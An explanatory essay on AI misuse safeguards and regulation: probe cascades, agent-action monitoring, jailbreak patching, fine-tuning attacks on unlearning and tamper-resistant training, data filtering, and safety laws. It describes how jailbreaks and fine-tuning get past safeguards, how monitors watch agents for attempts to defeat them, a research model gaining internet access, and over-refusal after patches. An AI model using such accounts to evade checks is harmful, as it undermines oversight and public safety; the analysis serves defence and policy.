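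The probe in Google's cascade can classify an exchange as harmful on its own, while the probe in Anthropic's can only clear an exchange or pass it on. Google's system treats a score below a lower threshold as harmless and a score above an upper threshold as harmful, and sends only the uncertain cases in between to a full language model. The best probes did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. One cascade made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide.

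Probes based on this research now run in versions of Gemini that the public uses. But Kramár and colleagues report that the new techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. They studied only users' messages and left Gemini's answers to later work, so their probes would not catch a harmful answer to a message that looked innocent.

OpenAI also uses a staged check. As Cunningham and colleagues describe it, a quick classifier first determines whether a conversation is about biology, and a second one that takes more compute examines those that are. Sorting by topic is simpler than looking for signs of an attack, but a biology company's traffic would presumably all go to the second stage. Three leading developers now use some form of cascade. Anthropic's and Google's papers cite earlier work by each other's researchers, so ideas about probes have moved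 between these two firms, but both were already working on safeguards.

### What happens after a flag

The simplest response to a flag is a block, in which the system rejects the message or cuts off the answer and shows the user a notice. This is safe when the flag is right, but a mistaken flag leaves an honest user without an answer. An attacker who is blocked also learns that the attempt failed and can try another.

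A developer can instead hand the request over to a weaker model, as Anthropic did with some requests when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The weaker model has its own safeguards and less knowledge that could be misused, but it can still answer harmless questions, perhaps slightly less well. Because a false alarm is then less disruptive to the user, the developer can flag more requests. Anthropic seems to have flagged too many with Fable 5. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company reduced the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false positives, while keeping them for fields such as virology and toxicology. This flexibility is useful, but it also means that a company can weaken a safeguard within weeks if customers complain.

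OpenAI has similar options. SC Media reports that it may block an answer, send the request to a safer or less capable model, or refer the case for enforcement. Reviewers consider whether the user has made similar requests before. OpenAI has banned some accounts belonging to state-backed hacking groups.

Reviewers can also detect patterns that a classifier can't, because a classifier judges one exchange at a time and someone planning an attack may ask 50 questions that each look like coursework. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's published November account of its safeguards, describes how AI agents and human staff look for users involved in cyberattacks, biological weapons or attempts to copy the model's abilities. They can combine evidence from several accounts. But they review exchanges afterwards, so a ban can't take back useful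 answers the user already has, though the investigators may be able to warn someone.

A flag or a red-team report can also reveal a jailbreak that the developer didn't know about. The developer can then gather examples, generate variations, and retrain the classifier to recognise them. This can be quick. After a jailbreak prompted US export controls in 2026, Anthropic had Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 back in service by 1 July, about three weeks after Fable 5's launch. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only a technique Anthropic already knew about, so it gives little idea of how well the classifier will block the next one. The main benefit of a patch is that an attacker who spent weeks on the old technique has to start again.

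Developers have begun to monitor AI agents' actions in the same way as users' requests. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI now monitors its models in most uses inside and outside the company, including every internal use that involves tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes another cascade, in which detectors much like the probes above check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything worrying to automated investigators that use progressively more computing power. These examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. In August OpenAI put the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored. That is far more than Anthropic's production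 classifiers seem to need for chat, presumably because a long series of actions is harder to judge than an answer. People can also be slower than the detectors. When a research model gained limited internet access in September, the monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but 日本時事新聞 reports that it took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI also has a system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of someone giving the instruction.

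### What each extra layer adds

Suppose a hosted model has three layers of protection, such as an input classifier, refusal training and an output classifier, and each misses 10% of harmful requests. If the layers fail independently, then out of 1,000 harmful requests, 100 get past the first layer, 10 get past the second and 1 gets past the third, for a combined miss rate of 0.1%.

The combined system misses far more harmful requests if the layers share a weakness. Suppose that 5% of harmful requests use a disguise that fools all three layers, and that the layers fail independently on the rest. Each layer still misses 10% of harmful requests, so a developer who tested them one at a time would see no difference from the first case. But the combined system misses all 50 disguised requests and almost none of the others. That is about 5% of harmful requests, 50 times as many as before.

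| Share of harmful requests that fool all three layers | Number that get through, out of 1,000 |
|---:|---:|
| 0% | 1 |
| 1% | about 11 |
| 5% | about 50 |
| 10% | 100 |

In the bottom row, the second and third layers add nothing. The 5% row is perhaps the most useful to a developer deciding what to do next. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would leave the number at about 50. Catching most of the disguised requests, so that only 1% get past every layer, would reduce it to about 11.

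A probe and a classifier that works from the text make somewhat different errors, which is a good reason to combine them. Cunningham and colleagues compared their safeguards' results on the same jailbreak attempts and found that the probe's results differed more from a text classifier's than two text classifiers' results differed from each other. Combining the probe with one text classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two text classifiers, even though the probe used almost no compute. The errors still overlap to some extent. The probe and the classifiers were trained on similar examples, and a kind of attack missing from those examples could get past all of them.

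The table also treats harmful requests as random, but attackers can search for a disguise that works and then reuse it. An attacker who has found one has a close to 100% chance of getting through, whatever the average. A universal jailbreak is a shared weakness of this kind.

An attacker who makes enough attempts will probably get past even independent layers. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, someone who can make 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer closes the account after ten flagged attempts, the chance falls to about 1%. Banning accounts can therefore reduce the risk more than adding another classifier, as long as the attacker can't open 100 new accounts.

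## The view that protection must be built into the model itself

Banning an account does not stop an attacker who has his own copy of the model, and he may not need a data centre to run it. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model that anyone can download, can run on two Apple desktop computers.

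A hosted model is in the same position once somebody steals its weights. In both cases the developer's classifiers no longer offer any protection, however widely the leading firms have copied them. People who think protection must be built into the model therefore want at least some safeguards that remain in place when the weights are copied.

Refusal training is built into the model, but it is easy to remove because information about toxins, for example, stays in the model, which has only been trained not to discuss it. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier researchers who compared the effect of such training to a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. Someone with the weights can undo it by fine-tuning the model, a short further round of training. Three other methods aim for more lasting protection. Data filtering keeps dangerous material out of the training data, unlearning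 tries to remove the knowledge afterwards, and tamper-resistant training is meant to make the model harder to fine-tune for harm.

### Changing a model that already knows too much

Unlearning is attractive because a developer can apply it to a finished model. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, describe one of the strongest methods, called RMU. The developer trains the model so that dangerous text produces nearly random internal activity, which leaves the later layers without meaningful information, while activity on harmless text stays close to what it was. Circuit breaking is a related method that pushes the activity on dangerous text away from its original direction instead of towards a random one.

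Circuit breaking disrupts a model's use of dangerous knowledge without reliably deleting it. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models protected this way on encyclopaedia text that contained no dangerous biology, the protection quickly stopped working. A hospital that fine-tuned such a model on its own documents might therefore accidentally undo the safeguard.

Tamper-resistant training rehearses the attack in advance. In a well-known version called TAR, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model for harm, checks how harmful the result is, and adjusts the original model so that the same attack would achieve less. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, give the full mathematics. In simplified form, the developer tries to minimise

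$$\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[L_{\text{harm}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda\, L_{\text{ordinary}}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $a(\theta)$ for the weights after a simulated attack $a$. The first term measures how strongly the attacked model tends to give harmful answers rather than refusals, averaged over many simulated attacks. A model that was useless for everything would do well on that term, so the second term penalises any loss of ordinary ability, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty.

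SEAM, another method, tries to prepare the model so that the weight changes that improve its harmful answers also make it worse at ordinary tasks. An attacker who fine-tunes it for harm should end up with a model too damaged to be much help.

These methods have done badly in tests by other researchers. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed earlier tests and concluded that attackers could consistently undo existing techniques within several hundred fine-tuning steps (small updates to the weights) or fewer. Two groups found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. In 2026 Kuo and colleagues found that models protected by TAR or SEAM gave harmful answers less than 10% of the time before simple, well-known attacks, and between 16% and 96% of the time afterward. Attackers can use methods that the developer did not think to train against.

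It is also hard to tell whether newer methods are any better, because researchers have tested them against different attacks and judged them by different standards. *TamperBench* (2026) attempts to fix this by running a common set of nine tampering attacks on 21 open-weight models. A shared test makes it harder for researchers to report only the attacks that their method survives.

### Deep Ignorance

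If knowledge is so hard to remove from a model, a developer might do better to leave it out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues at the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models from scratch with and without text about risky biology.

Their filter works in two stages. The first searches each training document for key terms, which a language model drew from about 24,000 documents on biology that could be relevant to weapons. About 92% of training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. The rest went to a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled examples to tell worrying documents from ordinary biology. Because the first stage is only a word search, the whole filter used less than 1% of the computing power that training needed.

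The researchers then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter removed every document that the word list caught, without using the classifier. This was a little over 8% of the documents in the main phase of training, and certainly included a lot of harmless biology. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text more than once, so that all the models had the same amount of training.

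The researchers tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons research but fairly harmless in itself. Choosing the longest of the four answers was right 46% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. So the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder version that never showed the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, but about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

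The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter was meant to remove. The filtered models still showed little of the unwanted knowledge. They resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after training, and fine-tuning on ordinary text didn't restore the knowledge.

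The 10,000-step attack by O'Brien and colleagues took about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips, and they don't claim that 10,000 steps is a lot. Anyone equipped to run 100 steps can probably run several thousand. They think an attacker would find it harder to get good training material. The collection they used, along with its test questions, cost its creators more than $200,000, and a genuinely dangerous collection would take rarer expertise. That is an obstacle for one person working alone, but if a well-funded group restores the missing knowledge and publishes the new weights, everyone else can download them.

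The main weakness is that a filtered model can still use dangerous text that somebody gives it. In a test of 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, the filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking stopped this, which is a good reason to use both safeguards. However, no model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the text.

This weakness matters more now that people use models as agents. In 2025 it was reasonable to think it mattered little, and O'Brien and colleagues argued in a footnote that a person who can search for the text could simply read it. But an agent can find a few hundred papers, work out which ones apply, and turn them into a plan, which a novice with the same papers usually can't do. The weakness can also be useful for a hosted model, because the developer could leave the dangerous biology out of the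 model and connect the model to a database of that material only for trusted users.

The researchers also trained models on false biology, hoping that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than missing knowledge would be to fill in. They found no compelling evidence that this helped, and training the filtered models further on the false documents often raised their scores on the test.

### Filtering by token

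Filtering out whole documents discards harmless text along with the dangerous text. For example, a 2,000-token article about monitoring sewage for disease might have 60 tokens on how a virus became more infectious. A filter that works by document has to remove the whole article or keep all of it, including those 60 tokens. Rathi and Radford's filter can remove the 60 and keep the rest.

The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, too few to be dangerous, so the researchers used medicine as a stand-in for the knowledge to remove and biology for the neighbouring knowledge to keep. A small classifier labelled each token as medical or not, using the text on both sides because a word like "virus" could belong to virology or to computer security. In one version of the method, the medical tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model wasn't trained to predict them. In the stricter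 version, a placeholder also replaced them in the input.

With the stricter version, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Both methods worked better on larger models. On medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance, and one generated the false explanation that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Token filtering slightly reduced the model's knowledge of biology and had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

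Rathi and Radford also measured how much medical text it took to fine-tune the 1.8-billion-parameter models back to the level of an unfiltered one.

| Safeguard | Text needed to restore the knowledge (unlearning = 1) |
|---|---:|
| Unlearning (RMU) | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 |
| Token filtering, medical tokens visible | 3 |
| Token filtering, medical tokens hidden | 13 |

Document filtering does much worse here than in *Deep Ignorance*, where it beat the other safeguards tested by a factor of more than ten. The two studies differ in the subject they removed, the size of the models, the safeguards they compared and the threshold for a successful attack, so it is hard to say which result a developer should expect. Larger models also took less fine-tuning, as a share of their original training, to regain the removed knowledge. This held for every safeguard, though unlearning worsened fastest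 as models grew.

One worry about filtering is that a model trained without material on a dangerous subject may fail to recognise and refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford found that this depends on the filter. After the same refusal training, the model with hidden medical tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The model with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The researchers think token filtering worked better because the model only has to detect that a subject is unfamiliar. But the token-filtered model was poor at telling one unfamiliar subject from another, such as neurology from infectious disease, so a developer would struggle to make it refuse one and discuss the other.

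### What open-weight developers have adopted

Rathi and Radford write that most leading labs do some basic filtering, and cite documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta, all of which have published open-weight models. It is unclear how much this filtering achieves. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none of the developers that had mentioned filtering gave precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked that the filtering had worked.

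OpenAI filtered some hazardous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss, the pair of open-weight models it released in August 2025, but it didn't rely on this filtering. It assumed that somebody would try to adapt the models for harmful use, so its own researchers tried first. They fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible at hacking exercises and at biological tasks with access to a web browser. The resulting model was still less capable than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" threshold, and was at most slightly better at biology than open-weight models already available.

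This kind of test is useful because its conclusion doesn't depend on any safeguard holding, but it stops being reassuring once a fine-tuned model crosses the threshold. The developer would then need a safeguard that survives tampering, which nobody has convincingly shown, or would have to keep the weights private. Meta now withholds some of its weights. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that the company wants to keep its more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary. In its announcement of Muse Spark Open, Meta says it added safety training because the weights would be public and tested for the most severe risks under its own framework. It doesn't mention filtering, although it may have done some.

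The most informative case is Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, examined it in July 2026. It scored 32% on a test of writing software exploits, the highest of any open-weight model until then. TechInformed reports that the model's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

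Moonshot took more care with the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. In October it announced that it had removed cyber-related data from the model's training while keeping general coding tasks. "We aim not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier" of hacking ability, the company said in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026). About a week earlier, China had proposed to ban exports of AI that generates malware, which may also have influenced Moonshot's decision. The weights were on the model-hosting site Hugging Face by 5 November, according to *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (TechNode, 2026).

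*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes what Moonshot did in more detail. The company noticed that the model was steadily improving at finding and exploiting software flaws, though nobody had set out to teach it this. It traced the skill to security material in the general data for a middle stage of training, and to security tasks in a later stage where the model learns by trial and error. It removed both, then tested the model on writing working exploits for recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The released model solved 81.0% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the security material and tasks left in.

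The filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker would still have a model that succeeds at four tasks in five and is better at them than Kimi K3. The effect was probably small partly because Moonshot started filtering late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a version of Kimi K3 with further training, so it presumably kept what Kimi K3 had already learned about security, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the first token. Moonshot is one of the few developers to have published such a comparison, and Maier suggests asking other companies for the same figures.

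### How cleanly knowledge can be separated

Biologists have the most obvious complaint about filtering, because the papers that might help someone make a virus more dangerous also help people design vaccines. A university that depends on open-weight models would get one that lacks this knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* offers only partial reassurance, because its tests of ordinary ability were broad exams, and a model could pass those and still be a poor assistant in a virology laboratory. Token filtering should reduce the loss, but Rathi and Radford still saw a small drop in biology performance. A laboratory can fill the gap by giving the model the relevant papers or fine-tuning it on them, but an attacker can do the same, and the developer of an open-weight model can't control who does.

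In cybersecurity the two kinds of knowledge overlap much more. A programmer who can't recognise a memory error will write insecure code, and recognising one is most of the skill needed to find one in somebody else's software. Moonshot's experience suggests that a model trained on enough code learns to hack anyway. Kimi K3 also provides some evidence against this, because it was close to the leading models in general ability but much weaker at exploits. TechInformed reports that it did not take control of the program in any of 41 tasks involving part of the Chrome browser, while the best models in the comparison did so in 20 on average.

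The Decoder suggests a reason why Kimi K3 was weaker at hacking than at programming. Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training the model on answers from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking questions, so those answers would contain little about hacking. If that is what happened, Anthropic's safeguards on a hosted model accidentally filtered a competitor's training data, and hacking skill can lag behind programming skill, at least for a while. By October, more training had narrowed the gap enough for Moonshot to start removing data on purpose.

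One objection, likely to matter more with time, is that a capable model may work out what the developer removed from its training data. A model that has read all of microbiology except the dangerous parts might fill in the rest by reasoning. Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering works better on larger models doesn't settle this. Their largest model was about 1,500 times smaller than Kimi K3, and they measured what the models had learned from text, not what they could deduce given tools and hours to think.

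How serious this is probably depends on the field. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that come from a small number of documents, and fails for general tendencies such as being abusive, which need no special knowledge. Much of the knowledge needed to grow a virus consists of precise facts that were discovered by experiment and that a model can't easily work out by reasoning. By contrast, a model can look for flaws in a program by reading the code, trying an exploit and revising it when it fails. Even if a developer removed every article about hacking from the training data, the model could still be good at programming and learn by practising. On this reasoning, filtering could protect an open-weight model against biological misuse for some time, perhaps several generations of models, but against cyberattacks for a much shorter time.

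## The view that law and shared standards must set the minimum

Filtering a model's training data protects people only if the developer chooses to do it. Filtering costs the developer money and can remove skills that customers want, while most of the people it would protect from an epidemic or a cyberattack will never be customers. Some firms will therefore spend too little on it unless the same rule binds them all. In a letter to the US Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined organisations such as Consumer Reports and Common Cause in asking the government to set mandatory standards. They argued that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules".

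A hypothetical example shows how this can happen even when firms want to be careful. Suppose firms A and B each earn $100 million a year from similar models. A good safeguard costs a firm $25 million a year. If only one firm has it, that firm also loses $5 million of business a year to the other because of false positives. Each unprotected model causes an expected $100 million of harm to the public a year. It also costs A and B an expected $20 million each, because a disaster involving either model would scare customers away from both.

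| $ million a year | B has the safeguard | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A has the safeguard | A earns 75, B earns 75, public loses 0 | A earns 50, B earns 85, public loses 100 |
| A does not | A earns 85, B earns 50, public loses 100 | A earns 60, B earns 60, public loses 200 |

Each firm earns $10 million more by going without the safeguard, whatever the other does. So both go without and earn $60 million each, although they would each earn $75 million if both had it. The public's loss doesn't affect their decision, however large it is. A rule requiring both firms to have the safeguard would leave everyone in the table better off, as long as breaking it cost a firm more than $10 million.

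The race to the top is an attempt to change the same numbers. The careful firm would install the safeguard without a law if a better reputation were worth more than $10 million to it. This may well happen at some firms, but supporters of regulation doubt that it will happen at all of them, and an attacker needs only one firm without the safeguard.

Firms might ask for regulation partly because, as the table also shows, each would accept the cost if its rival had to pay it too. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for governments to set safety standards and for laws requiring them to test the most advanced models before release. OpenAI also wants governments to enact safety and security requirements and to strengthen them as models improve.

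### What existing laws require

A law can require models to reach a certain level of protection, or require developers to publish and follow a safety plan. Most existing laws on frontier models take the second approach.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to setting a minimum. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. The developer must then assess and reduce that risk. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which obliges them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets certain criteria.

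The code's safety and security chapter covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A developer must decide in advance how much of each risk it will accept, and must not release a model that exceeds that level. Its safeguards must withstand jailbreaks and harmful fine-tuning given how it releases the model, so an open-weight developer shouldn't be able to rely on a classifier that users can delete. The chapter gives data filtering, input and output checks, refusal training and staged access as examples, but the developer chooses which safeguards to use. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on this chapter, shows what a hypothetical company's framework might look like.

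The developer is the first to define acceptable risk, but the European Commission can disagree. The Next Web reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% is €600 million, which is probably more than it would save by skimping on safeguards. Signing the code is optional, and Meta declined in July 2025, but the Act's duties also apply to companies that don't sign.

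California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets each developer decide how strong its safeguards must be. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain that the law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving government bodies some power to check their claims. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it will reduce catastrophic risks, including those from models that only its own staff use. But SB 53 doesn't specify how hard a model must be to jailbreak. Stelling and colleagues note that the state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

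Enforcing each company's own safety framework can penalise the wrong company. Suppose one developer promises that no red team will find a universal jailbreak within 40 hours, and another promises to apply safeguards "as appropriate". If a red team finds a universal jailbreak for both models in ten hours, the first developer has violated its framework and the second probably hasn't. A company's lawyers would therefore advise it to promise less.

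Many frameworks already resemble the second developer's. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The frameworks often used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps such as pausing development. Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors, which would let them all lower their standards together. The scores date from 2025 and cover written commitments, so a company may do more than it promises, but a law that enforces those commitments can't make it do so.

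New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to SB 53. The news site The Paypers reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An audit can reveal that a company isn't keeping its commitments, but passing one means little if those commitments are weak. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei classes all three state laws as transparency measures and writes that Anthropic supported them because it was too early to know which specific requirements would work.

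China has set a numerical minimum for refusals. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*, issued by its cybersecurity standards committee in 2024, requires providers to keep a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and to test the model on a random sample of at least 300 of them. The model must refuse at least 95% of that sample, and no more than 5% of a second sample of questions that it should answer. The listed harms are mostly political and other unlawful content, so a model could probably pass and still help someone grow a virus. In November 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the national planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems.

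| Law, code or standard | What it requires of safeguards | Who decides how strong they must be |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Keep severe risks acceptable, and withstand jailbreaks and tampering | The developer, but the Commission can disagree |
| California's SB 53 | Follow a published plan | The developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | Follow a published plan | The developer |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Follow a published plan, with annual audits from 2028 | The developer |
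| China's 2024 requirements | Refuse at least 95% of a sample of banned questions | The state, mainly for unlawful content |

### The Fable 5 case and the search for a common standard

The US has no law like these, but in June 2026 the government acted against a model because of a weakness in its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak that got Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for all customers, although the government hadn't ordered it to. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable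 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, adds that the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier against the jailbreak.

Anthropic maintains that the jailbreak was minor. In its tests, every other model it tried could write the same exploit code, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, and Greenberg Traurig's account of the government's concern comes from Anthropic's statement. If Anthropic is right, though, the government cut off a new model over exploit code that people could already get from other models. The fix also made Fable 5 block more harmless programming requests.

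The two sides had no agreed way to judge how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for this, and *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum proposed one in November. It resembles CVSS, the software industry's system for rating security flaws. Anthropic's draft scored a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many harmful tasks it works for, how much effort an attack with it takes, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon jailbreak would score near the bottom on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are sound, whereas a published universal jailbreak that worked on the first attempt would score high on all four.

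A severity scale ranks jailbreaks so that a developer knows which to fix first, but it doesn't set how well protected a model must be before release. FAR.AI, a research organisation, has tried to fill that gap with its proposed Minimal Standard. Older standards mostly cover management. A company can get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, by having suitable procedures, even if its model is easy to jailbreak.

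In the United States, this work falls largely to a centre in the Department of Commerce. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Johnson gives its current name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though many people still call it CAISI. The new name fits the federal government's recent decision to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate.

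The centre tests models and their safeguards, and works with companies on voluntary standards. It tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the fix. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that testing is officially voluntary, including under a framework for measuring hacking ability that the White House completed in August. Companies may feel they have little choice. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations only after the government approved this on 26 June. Hashim and colleagues write that a licensing law would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

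The White House also has a voluntary accord under which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). By the end of January they are to write standards for their internal controls and set up independent committees to review whether they keep to the accord. But the companies and the government haven't yet fully defined the "key areas" that the controls should monitor, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制*, 2026). Until they do, auditors will struggle to judge whether the controls work.

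Scientists have made more progress in agreeing on what research is still needed. After a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of American and Chinese AI companies, published a consensus on research priorities. They want practical thresholds for unacceptable biological risk, and tests of whether somebody can retrain dangerous knowledge into an open-weight model. The document gives some support to people who want rules, though it sets none itself. Its contributors concluded that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them.

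### Proposals for a binding minimum

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned American policy document from November, proposes a common hazard scale modelled on the United States' categories for nuclear facilities and on biosafety levels, which set the precautions laboratories must take with each kind of germ. Federal agencies would define levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and specify the safeguards that a model at each level must have. Federal examiners inside the companies would check that the safeguards match the risk.

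The main attraction of a shared minimum is that two companies with equally dangerous models would have to protect them equally well. At present, the companies might not agree on how dangerous the models are. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) points out that company frameworks differ substantially in how they define and test their thresholds. It cites an earlier finding that no model report met a standard set of criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests.

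The agencies would have six months to publish the scale, which seems optimistic. A biosafety level applies to an organism whose properties are fairly stable and well studied. A model becomes more dangerous when someone connects it to better tools or fine-tunes it, so the agencies would have to specify the equipment and skill they assume an attacker has. They would also need a reliable way to measure the strength of each safeguard.

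The three bills in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models would all put a new regulator in the Department of Commerce. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, the strongest. It would require models to meet government standards and place government evaluators inside the companies. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence for each advanced model before release. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. According to her office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the July version relied on independent verifiers licensed by the government. They would judge whether a very large developer's safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which goes further than checking whether it follows its own plan. The penalty would be up to $1 million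 per violation per day, so within 11 days a single violation could cost a firm more than the $10 million it gains in the two-firm example.

| Proposal | Who decides how strong safeguards must be | Who tests | Would it slow development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November framework | Federal agencies, through a hazard scale | Federal examiners inside companies | Not covered |
| SAFE AI Act | Government | Government evaluators inside companies | Yes, it could limit the growth of capabilities |
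| MONITOR Act | Government, through licences | Independent verifiers | No direct limits |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed verifiers | Licensed verifiers | No direct limits |
| Amodei's proposals | Government | Government or authorised private testers | Yes, through speed limits and pauses |

Amodei has asked for a binding law in stages. In June he proposed a system like the one for aircraft, in which a qualified third party would test models trained with more than a certain amount of compute for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block a model with unacceptable risks. By November he had five principles for legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself, and pacing the whole frontier.

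Johnson describes two ways the government could do the pacing. It could limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, or stop them from training and deploying new models until they have suitable safeguards. Amodei is open to both but prefers the second, because a company could then end its pause sooner by improving its safeguards. In the two-firm example, this would turn the safeguard from an expense into something a firm needs to sell its next model. This approach would work only if the test for ending a pause were hard to pass with weak safeguards, and the company's own tests shouldn't be the only evidence.

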